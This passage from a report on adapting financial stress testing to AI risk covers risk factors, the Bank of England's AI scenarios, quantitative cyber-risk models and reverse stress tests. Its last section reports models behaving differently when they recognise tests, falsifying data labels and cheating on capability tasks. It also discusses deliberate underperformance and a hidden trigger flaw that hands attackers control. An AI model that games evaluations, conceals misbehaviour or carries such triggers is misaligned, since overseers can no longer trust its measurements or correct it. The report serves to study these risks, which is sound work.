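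A developer that failed a test could delay a release, restrict access or retrain the model. These remedies work best before release. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot recall them. Judge, like Barr, credits public money with making the 2009 test credible, but a fund cannot fix an unsafe model the way the US Treasury could fill a bank's capital shortfall. An AI supervisor would need other ways to contain the harm, such as the power to suspend a service or a plan to protect likely targets. Announcing a weakness in a model that was already public might also show attackers where to look.

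Past crises provide little data for calibration. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause, for example, several million deaths. Its historical parallels include the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people, and Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly destroyed 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. These events are too small to estimate a loss function for millions of deaths, and because modern AI played no part in either, they don't show how much difference it would make.

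For these reasons, a single pass mark for AI developers, like the capital ratio for banks, would be hard to justify. The other half of the method, which changes several conditions at once and looks for weaknesses, requires much less, mainly a good list of conditions.

### Where to look for risk factors

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the law. Developers that sign the part on safety must identify the large-scale risks that their most capable models pose and write scenarios for each. According to Chin, the code names four such risks: cyber-attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also groups the sources of risk into a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, which are features of the model's surroundings that let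 it act, such as its tools, permissions and the number of copies running at once.

These groups would make a reasonable start for a list of risk factors, but they centre on the model. We can find factors further along the route to harm by following a transmission channel. Chin draws one for each of six risks. In the biological example, a company develops a design tool, and a malicious person uses it to design a pathogen, then produces and releases the pathogen. The tool's capability matters at the start of the channel, the attacker's laboratory skills in the middle, and the speed of the public health response at the end.

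Chin also classifies the risks along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether humans or AI systems cause it, whether one agent or several are involved, and whether the causal path is linear. These dimensions are mostly categories, which a scenario designer cannot scale up, but some point to quantities that can change. For example, the number and skill of attackers matter if harm is intentional, and the number of organisations relying on the same systems matters if harm arises from many systems interacting.

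Chin labels the reach of biological and other weapons "internalised", meaning that the harm falls mainly on people directly involved in the activity, but most victims of a pandemic would have no connection to the AI system or the attacker. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that the six risks are not exhaustive. Each channel also represents only one scenario, without an estimate of its probability or severity.

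Convergence Analysis uses the term "strategic parameters" for features of the world that determine which policies would work, such as the time until very powerful AI arrives and the difficulty of making it safe. It adds that one actor may be able to change a parameter that another has to accept. For example, a developer can choose to build a less capable AI system, while a hospital has to take the capability of AI systems as given.

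### Nine candidate factors

The following list combines these sources with the Bank of England's account of what will favour cyber attackers or defenders:

| Factor | How to measure it | Who controls it | What tends to move with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Length and difficulty of the cyber or biology tasks a model completes | Developers | Autonomy, attackers' access, competition |
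| Harmful propensity | Share of test runs in which a model takes a harmful step nobody requested | Developers, imperfectly, through training | Capability, autonomy |
| Autonomy and tools | Permissions, number of copies, hours of work between human checks | Developers and their customers | Capability, competition |
| Safeguard strength | Hours that experts need to get past the safeguards | Developers | Attackers' skill, competition |
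| Attackers' access | Time until freely available models catch up, cost of each task | Developers, cloud companies, governments | Capability, safeguard strength |
| Attackers' number and skill | Police and intelligence reports, observed attacks | Governments, in part | Access, international tension |
| Society's defences | Days needed to fix a software flaw or detect an outbreak | Governments, software makers, health services | Capability, attackers' skill |
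| Competitive pressure | Time spent on testing before release, gap between leading developers | Developers jointly, investors, governments | Capability, autonomy, safeguard strength |
| Shared dependence | Share of vital services that rely on one model or provider | Customers and their regulators | Autonomy, capability |

Researchers have made the most progress in measuring capability. In one test by the AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a difficult reverse-engineering problem in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert needed about 12 hours. But even this factor is becoming harder to measure. The longest task in the institute's set of narrow cyber tasks takes a person 12 hours, and once a model completes nearly every task in the set, evaluators cannot tell how much more it can do.

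Scenarios can also start from an existing estimate of attackers' access to advanced AI. The Bank of England cites evidence that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may lag the best closed models by only four to eight months. The safeguards on open-weight models are often easy to remove. A moderate scenario might halve the lag, and a severe one might assume that somebody steals a leading model's weights, which would cut the lag to zero.

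Propensity is much harder to measure, because a rate measured in tests may not hold in real use, and experiments have produced model behaviour that few people would have thought to list. Competitive pressure has no accepted measure. For example, a short period of testing before release might mean that a developer is rushing or that it has become more efficient.

The last column of the table is mostly judgement. The search for a worst case in the theory section needs a correlation for each of the 36 pairs that the nine factors form, and nobody has the data to estimate them. For some pairs, experts cannot even be sure whether the correlation is positive or negative. For example, higher capability helps attackers find flaws in software, but it also helps defenders find them earlier. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in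 open-source software, and had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the people who maintain it. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

Whether this leaves society safer depends on how fast people can check and install the repairs. The Bank of England warns that installing many repairs in a hurry could itself cause errors and outages. A designer should therefore try one scenario in which defences improve as capability rises and another in which they weaken because the extra work overwhelms the defenders.

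The column on control also helps in setting a scenario's starting conditions. These should be conditions the developer cannot choose, such as a rival's early release or a sudden rise in attackers' skill. The scenario should then test whether the developer's planned response would work quickly enough. A plan to strengthen safeguards is a management action, like a bank's plan to raise capital, so the scenario should not assume that safeguards will hold because of it. Several developers might also plan the same response, such as calling in the same few security firms, which could not help all of them at once.

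### How combinations multiply

Each new factor multiplies the number of possible scenarios. Korinek's three dates for AGI and Anthropic's three levels of difficulty make nine combinations, which one person can think through in an afternoon. Nine factors with three settings each make 19,683 combinations.

Convergence Analysis describes several attempts to deal with this. Hua and Belfield studied how well European competition law would work under different paths of AI development. They used four variables with three possible values each and a fifth with six, which makes 486 combinations. They mostly considered the variables one at a time, which made the work manageable but hid the effects of combining them, and those effects can reverse a conclusion. For example, someone who would normally prefer AGI to arrive late might prefer it early if making it safe turned out to be easy, because people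 would get the benefits sooner.

Kilian and colleagues listed 14 parameters with 47 values between them, which make 15,116,544 combinations, too many to review one by one. They instead asked experts for forecasts on each parameter and used a computer to find combinations that fitted together. This produced four scenarios, each with its own story. The method is an efficient way to cut down the list, but the experts' forecasts determine which combinations remain, so the scenarios will share any blind spot the experts have in common.

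Clarke and colleagues instead drew a diagram of how 26 parameters influence one another and the chance of catastrophe. An analyst can use such a diagram to change one parameter and trace the effects, much as a bank traces a rise in unemployment through to loan losses. However, an error in one link can distort everything that follows. Convergence Analysis doubts that a simple diagram can represent anything as complex and unprecedented as existential risk from AI. Later modellers have put numbers on such links, which makes errors easier to find but does not remove them.

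The nine factors in the table show how pruning works in practice. Suppose a designer wants scenarios in which somebody uses AI to help build a biological weapon:

1. The designer keeps the five factors that matter most for this kind of misuse: capability, safeguard strength, attackers' access, attackers' skill and society's defences. With three settings each, they make 243 combinations.
2. Using only two settings, current and adverse, leaves 32.
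3. In the adverse setting for access, attackers have their own copy of the model and can strip out its safeguards. Combinations in which the safeguards nevertheless stay at their current strength make no sense. There are eight of these, so 24 remain.

A small group of experts could discuss 24 scenarios and pick a few that call for different responses. If all the conditions worsen together, for instance, the best response may be to delay the model. If only society's defences are weak, better monitoring for outbreaks may help more.

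Each step of the pruning can also discard something important. Dropping propensity, which seems sensible because a human attacker starts the chain, could hide a real difference between models. A quirk in training might make one model provide dangerous details that the user did not know to ask for, and the 24 scenarios would not distinguish it from another model with the same measured capability and safeguards. A designer can reduce this danger by recording what was dropped and checking it against new test results, though this works only for flaws that somebody has observed.

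### The Bank of England's AI scenarios

The Bank of England's 2026 AI scenario exercises test whether the financial system could cope with trouble that AI causes, not whether any AI model is safe.

The exercises followed pressure from Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had called for AI-specific stress tests and accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, rejected that charge on 1 April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, said the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption and working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests. By late November, the main exercises were:

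| Exercise | Adverse conditions | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Staff analysis, July 2026 | Investors lose confidence in AI companies | UK economy and banks |
| Current system-wide exercise | A deep global recession, with lower AI valuations and slower AI development | Credit from private markets |
| Operational test for 2027 | Disruption that involves frontier AI | Financial firms' ability to restore services |
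| Authorities' exercise, December 2026 | Several frontier AI incidents at once | Coordination between authorities |
| Simulations of trading agents | AI agents make similar trades during market stress | Stability of markets |

In the July analysis, American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe debt. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points, with about half of the fall due to higher borrowing costs and a little over a third due to share prices. The Bank concluded that its earlier stress tests, which UK banks had withstood, already covered an economic shock of this size. Although the cause was new, the losses would reach banks through familiar channels. The Bank cautioned that the results could have been worse if government bond markets had also come under pressure.

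The Bank of England's voluntary *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* examines how financial firms would respond to and recover from disruption such as a cyber-attack. The 2026 round concerns the failure of a cloud computing provider, and the Bank will publish its findings in the summer of 2027. The Bank plans a frontier AI scenario for the 2027 round, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In research by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of the firms that responded expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

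The Bank of England is considering turmoil caused by AI as one option for its next system-wide exercise, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The Bank had made no decision by October.

The share-price and cyber scenarios need opposite moves in AI capability. Investors lose money if AI turns out less capable than they hoped, while attackers become more dangerous if it turns out more capable. A single scenario for "AI risk" would hide one of these dangers, just as a single move in interest rates hid the losses of one of the two trading firms in the theory section. A designer has to say whose losses the scenario should measure before choosing an adverse value for any of the nine factors.

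The simulations of trading agents come closest to testing AI itself, because researchers study how the agents behave, but even there the harm is a market crash. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) acknowledges a wider problem, that recent incidents illustrate how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers, Reuters) reports that on the day the Bank published it, Governor Andrew Bailey called for more international cooperation, especially with China, to test new AI models before and after their release.

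## Quantitative models: a stress scenario for AI-enabled harm

To turn a list of risk factors into a stress test, an analyst needs a loss function, and advanced AI has no settled one. In December 2025, a team led by the research organisation SaferAI proposed a way to build it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the yearly harm from one kind of attack by multiplying four quantities:

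expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Leading developers' safety frameworks set limits on what a model can do. Murray and colleagues object that capability is only a source of risk. Two models with equal hacking skill could cause very different amounts of harm if one helps with the step where attacks usually fail and the other with a step that was already easy.

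### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

The analysts first choose a scenario by combining a kind of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues' categories for cyber-attacks give 560 combinations. The analysts keep the realistic combinations, mostly those with precedents, in which AI might make a difference.

They then break the attack into steps. If an attacker has to complete every step, the analysts multiply the chances together. If either of two methods would do and the attacker can try both, they use

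P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

For example, an attacker with a 30% chance of tricking an employee and an independent 40% chance of exploiting a software flaw has a 58% chance of getting in. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI models. But an expert who judges a whole break-in can allow for routes that nobody wrote down, and splitting the break-in into a fixed list of parts leaves those routes out.

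The analysts next estimate the baseline, which is the risk if attackers get little or no help from AI. They use crime statistics and past cases, and a specialist reviews the result. As a check on the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the supporting arguments. The reviewer objected to all three, which was a good sign, though one reviewer is a very small sample.

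The analysts estimate the effect of AI with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve that task, meaning more than nine times out of ten, but nothing harder. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to succeed at a given step of the attack.

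The experts' answers link benchmark results to each part of the attack. When a developer releases a new model, the analysts can use its benchmark score to update the risk estimate without consulting the experts again.

The experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They discuss their answers and then revise them. Completing one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, and few people know enough about both AI and the relevant kind of attack.

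Finally, a computer draws thousands of possible values for every quantity and calculates the harm each time. The draws come from a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables that records which ones depend on which. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

With values of 1, 10 and 49, the average is 15. It is higher than the most likely value because the range extends much further above that value than below it.

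Each draw takes all its values from a single expert. An expert who thinks AI is very useful for one step often thinks the same of the next, and mixing experts' answers would hide this. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 20% chance and another gives each an 80% chance. Their overall chances for the two steps together are 4% and 64%, which average 34%. If each draw mixed the two experts' answers at random, the average would be 25%.

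### Nine kinds of cyber-attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The scenarios range from amateurs diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state conducting espionage, and include the sabotage of power networks.

The most detailed scenario concerns ransomware, software that encrypts a company's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. In the scenario, groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They also steal data and threaten to publish it.

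Murray and colleagues used a series of assumptions to estimate how many such groups exist. They started with about 700 criminal affiliates who use other people's ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right kind, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both encrypted and stole data, and that 29% of those broke in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500.

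The chance of success depends on nine uncertain steps. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles:

| Step, without AI | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through a software flaw | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Explore the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
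| Collect valuable data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control of the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The product of the most likely values is about 6.4%. Murray and colleagues also assume that about 30% of technically successful attacks lead to a ransom payment.

The estimates are not fully consistent. One of the three calculations behind the figure of 200 attempts divides the number of successful attacks in past records by an assumed success rate of about 10%, which gives 350 attempts. With a rate of 6.4%, the same calculation gives about 550, more than the high estimate of 500. The baseline is therefore quite uncertain even before anyone estimates the effect of AI. However, because Murray and colleagues published each step of their reasoning, a critic can find the inconsistency and suggest a correction.

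### What the experts and the language model estimated

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to measure AI capability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The best results available in October 2025 were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. They compared the baseline with AI at that level and with a hypothetical AI that can reliably complete every task.

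Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario, five for each of ten risk factors, and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. A human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

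They tested this substitute on the ransomware scenario. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

The nine human experts also had trouble. One gave a value for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder.

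AI at the October 2025 level raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most for amateur invoice fraud. It lowered the estimate in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's rationale was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues identify the procedure itself as a second cause.

The earlier formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that without AI, the number of attackers has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 49. The formula gives an average of 15. An estimator who thinks AI will attract more attackers raises the most likely value to 11, but gives a narrower range of 5 to 17. The formula's average falls to 11, so the risk appears to fall even though the estimator expected it to rise. The language model often gave ranges that were too narrow in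 this way.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help rank risks. The ranking should also be treated with caution, because it depends mostly on a language model whose estimates differed greatly from those of the human experts in the only scenario where the two could be compared.

The study could overestimate harm because it assumes that attackers have full access to the AI despite any safeguards from its developer, and that defenders do not improve. It could also underestimate harm because the experts gave ranges for the average damage of an attack, while a stress test covers the rare attack that does a hundred times that much. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately.

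### Catastrophes that nobody has imagined

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider unidentified scenarios the central problem in estimating catastrophic risk from AI. A probability distribution assigns chances to a list of events, and for advanced AI that list is incomplete. An analyst with perfect estimates for nine scenarios could still miss a tenth. Drug regulators have an easier task because, although they may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is.

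Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a process called dark speculation to shrink the last group. One team invents catastrophes and describes them in detail. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the teams start again.

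The two teams should work independently, because someone who has spent weeks writing a scenario about a catastrophe is poorly placed to judge how likely it is.

Part of this already happens in terrorism insurance. For its 2024 survey, the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The program specified the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the contaminated area. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

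But the question was only about the cost of the explosion, assuming it happened. Underwriters would find it much harder to estimate how likely a hypothetical AI catastrophe is, because they have no claims from similar events. Carpenter and colleagues want estimates of both likelihood and cost.

In the simplest model, catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, each with its own loss. The expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. As an invented example, suppose that attacks of a familiar kind happen twice a year and cost $50 million each, or $100 million a year. If underwriters also expect a newly imagined attack once in 50 years, at a cost of $10 billion, that adds $200 million a year. An insurer that looked only at past claims would miss two thirds of the total.

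Carpenter and colleagues argue that, under reasonable assumptions about its cost, the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone. They add that it can reduce exaggerated fears, because somebody has to turn a vague worry into a specific story before an underwriter can price it.

They do not claim that the process can ever complete the list. If several teams working separately kept producing the same stories, they might have found most of the dangers, or they might have drawn on the same sources. Still, dark speculation fills a gap in the SaferAI method, which favours scenarios with precedents. Murray and colleagues say that a completely new kind of AI-enabled attack would require a different approach.

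### Working backwards from $10 billion

A reverse stress test starts with the harm, unlike the methods so far, which estimate the harm from a cause. All the figures in the following example are invented.

Criminals use AI agents to attack large companies, many of which have an AI assistant that can operate their computer systems. The loss function is a shorter version of the one above:

yearly loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

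| Factor | Median | Standard deviation of its log₁₀ | Range in about two thirds of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 0.3 | 25 to 100 |
| Success rate | 2% | 0.4 | 0.8% to 5% |
| Loss per success | $200 million | 0.5 | $63 million to $632 million |

In a median year, one attack succeeds and costs $200 million. The supervisor wants to know the most plausible way for the yearly loss to reach $10 billion, which is 50 times as much.

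The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so if those logarithms are normally distributed, the supervisor can use the reverse-test formula from the theory section. A 50-fold rise is an increase of 1.70 in log₁₀. If the factors are uncorrelated, the variances of their logarithms add up to 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.50, so the standard deviation of the yearly loss's logarithm is 0.71. A 50-fold rise is therefore 1.70 / 0.71 = 2.40 standard deviations, and the chance of a loss at least that large is 0.8%.

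Each factor contributes to the increase in log₁₀ of the total loss in proportion to its variance. Attempts account for 18% of the increase, the success rate for 32% and the loss per success for 50%. The resulting scenario has 101 attempts, a success rate of 7% and a loss of $1.41 billion per success.

No factor could plausibly do this alone. The number of attempts would have to rise to 2,500, or the success rate to 100%, or the loss per success to $10 billion. The last is the most plausible of the three, and even it is 3.40 standard deviations from normal.

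But the factors probably do not move independently. Better AI models could let criminals attack more companies, succeed more often and do more damage each time. If every pair of factors has a correlation of 0.5, the threshold is much closer:

| | Median year | Route to $10 billion, no correlation | Route to $10 billion, correlations of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 101 | 124 |
| Success rate | 2% | 7% | 7.3% |
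| Loss per success | $200 million | $1.41 billion | $1.11 billion |
| Distance in standard deviations | 0 | 2.40 | 1.73 |
| Chance of a loss this large or larger | 50% | 0.8% | 4.2% |

The correlation makes a year with $10 billion in losses about five times as likely but leaves the median yearly loss unchanged. The average yearly loss rises from about $750 million to $2.6 billion because the worst years become much worse.

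In the SaferAI methodology, Murray and colleagues do not model the correlation between the success rate and the number of attackers, though they expect more people to attempt an attack that works more often. They partly avoid the problem by estimating every quantity for a fixed level of AI capability. This removes the correlation caused by better models raising both factors, but criminals also copy one another's successes, which benchmark scores do not measure.

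### One flaw in every copy

Suppose the assistant that these companies use has a hidden flaw. When it reads an email with a certain combination of words, it gives the sender control of the company's systems. Criminals find the words, and their success rate rises from 2% to 40%.

In the invented model, a rise to 40% is a move of 3.25 standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in 1,750. That probability comes from ordinary variation in success rates as attackers improve their methods and companies repair their software. It does not depend on how often developers release a model with a serious flaw.

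The model also doesn't show that every copy of the assistant has the same flaw, so wording that works on one company also works on the others. If each of the 50 attempts had an independent 2% chance of success, 20 successes in one year would be practically impossible. With the shared flaw and a 40% success rate, 20 is the expected number.

The median yearly loss then becomes $4 billion. To reach $10 billion, the other two factors need to multiply the loss by only 2.5, which has about a 25% chance. The overall risk therefore depends heavily on how likely the flaw is:

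| Chance of the flaw in a given year | Chance of losing $10 billion or more |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 5.6% |

An analyst could add the flaw to the model as an on-off switch, but no past data show which row of this table is right. The result also depends on how many companies use the assistant. If only 30% of the targets use it, and the rest keep a success rate of 2%, the average rate rises to 13.4% and the chance of losing $10 billion, given the flaw, is about 7%.

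The flaw changes what the companies should prepare for. Without it, and with no correlation, the most plausible route to $10 billion is about seven successful attacks that cost $1.41 billion each. With it, the route is 64 attempts, of which about 25 succeed and cost $390 million each, so 25 companies might compete for help from the same few security firms.

The SaferAI method has a similar weakness in its inputs. If evaluators fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately performs badly, every scenario based on the evaluation results will underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh any other parameter once analysts include it.

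### Calibration when capability keeps rising

A bank can estimate default rates from decades of loans, but data on AI-enabled attacks go out of date quickly. According to Murray and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and the best score in their study was 55% by October 2025.

METR's measure of the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, known as the time horizon, offers another way to track capability. Suppose, as another invention, that each doubling of this length raises the attackers' median success rate by a quarter. With no correlation and no flaw, the chance of losing $10 billion in a year would change as follows under METR's older and newer estimates of the doubling time:

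| | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| After one year | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| After two years | 2.7% | 5.7% |

The supervisor therefore has to move the baseline as capability rises. A scenario that was extreme when the supervisor wrote it may be only moderately unlikely two years later, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

The least certain number here is how much the success rate rises with each doubling of task length. If it rose by half each time, the chance after two years of four-month doublings would be 18% instead of 5.7%. METR measures how fast the tasks lengthen, but its results do not show how much more often a real attack on a defended company would succeed. The success rate could even fall if AI helped defenders more than attackers.

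The UK AI Security Institute's tests are more relevant because they measure skill at cyber-attacks, but they do not include active defenders, so they cannot show whether this link holds either.

The supervisor could check the estimates against real losses, but losses arrive too slowly. The example predicts one successful attack a year. If the true rate doubled to two, there would be a 41% chance of seeing at most one in the next year. Over that year, at the faster pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would double three times.

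More frequent events would provide a faster check. Murray and colleagues' ransomware estimates imply that each criminal group will carry out many more attacks of this type once AI can complete all the BountyBench tasks. The researchers think the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. They also plan to publish predictions before controlled experiments that compare attackers with and without AI. If the predictions fail, they will know which estimates to revise. It will still be difficult to attribute a change in real attacks to one AI model, because several models and many defences will have improved at the same time.

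### What a breach should trigger

A supervisor who calculates a 4.2% chance of a $10 billion loss still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance before allowing a model's release. The paper leaves policymakers to decide how much risk society should tolerate.

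Aviation has such a limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires any failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support a claim that an aircraft meets this limit by testing parts they understand. Nobody can support a similar claim about an AI model nearly as well, so a limit for AI would have to allow for much greater uncertainty.

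Suppose the supervisor in the example allows at most a 1% chance of losing $10 billion in a year. If the factors are uncorrelated, the chance is 0.8% and the AI passes, but if the correlations are 0.5, the chance is 4.2% and it fails. The decision to release the AI would then depend on the correlations, which nobody can measure well. A developer allowed to choose them would have a reason to choose low ones. The supervisor should therefore set a range of correlations before seeing the results, and require the AI to pass at the unfavourable end.

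If the developer fails, it can use the model to estimate how much protection it must add. With correlations of 0.5, a safeguard that stopped three quarters of all attempts would reduce the chance to about 1%. The developer could delay the release until independent testers confirmed that the safeguard worked this well, or first release the AI to a few customers whose systems the developer could monitor.

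This calculation assumes that the safeguard fails at random in a quarter of attempts. If someone finds a trick that works against every copy of it, the safeguard may stop three quarters of attempts in January and none in February. The supervisor should also require some protections that do not depend on an estimated failure rate. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and finance, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable.

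Such guarantees are hard to give for the inner workings of an AI model, but a company can impose some limits from outside. For example, it can require a person to approve any command that would shut down a factory, and enforce this with ordinary software that the AI assistant cannot change. Criminals might still use the flaw to steal data, but they could not use it to stop production.

The developer also needs a way to turn off the faulty assistant quickly. In the route with 64 attempts, suppose somebody discovers the flaw after the first five and the developer disables every copy the same day. If the remaining 59 attempts have the usual 2% success rate, the expected loss is about $1.2 billion instead of $10 billion. The companies would suddenly lose a tool they rely on, so they would need to have practised working without it.

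## Experiments: model behaviour that risk-factor scenarios miss

The supervisor in the previous section underestimated the risk from the faulty assistant because no factor in the risk model represented the flaw. Experiments on real AI models have found several kinds of failure that a list of risk factors can miss. An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes the measured value of a factor wrong. Training may give it a tendency that nobody thought to list. Every copy of an AI model may have the same defect, and copies that do little harm alone may do much more when they communicate.

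### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. During one experimental training run, the share of tests in which the model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%.

The researchers also trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow rules against hiding its actions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also recognised tests more often. When the researchers removed signs of this awareness from its reasoning, covert actions became more common. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model noticing the tests.

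An invented example shows how a model's ability to recognise tests can distort a stress scenario. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. Evaluators would measure a rate of 9.8% if it recognised 2% of tests, 8.1% if it recognised 20.6%, and 5.5% if it recognised half. The rate in real use stays at 10%, so a supervisor who relied on the measurements would record an improvement when the model had only become better at recognising tests.

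Some models now often recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found mentions of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples of Astra's written reasoning at the highest reasoning setting. At a lower setting the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. These figures may understate how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

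In one of Apollo's tests, models labelled data for a simulated research project. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower. Apollo did not consider low rates like this substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days for its work.

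OpenAI tried to make its own tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had both Astra and Sol continue from there, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A judge model comparing the replays with the originals mistook Astra's replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's.

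Astra still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This result is better evidence of a real improvement than the label test, at least for coding work inside OpenAI.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that believes it is in a harmless simulation may attack targets it would leave alone if it thought they were real. Supervisors could raise every measured rate as a precaution, but this would block some models that were safe to release.

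### When a model cheats on the test

METR (2026) had trouble measuring even the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In June, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, to estimate its time horizon at a 50% success rate (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy the task did not allow. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same software.

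The result depended on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and the difference between them would matter a great deal in a stress scenario. In the earlier invented model of attacks on companies, each doubling of task length raised the attackers' success rate by a quarter. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, which would raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 0.8% to 3.8%. At one doubling every four months, that increase would take about 18 months of progress, yet every row of the table describes the same AI model.

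METR concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research. It based this on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI shared from benchmarks other than METR's own tasks. A supervisor could combine evidence in the same way, but cheating may affect several of the sources at once. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

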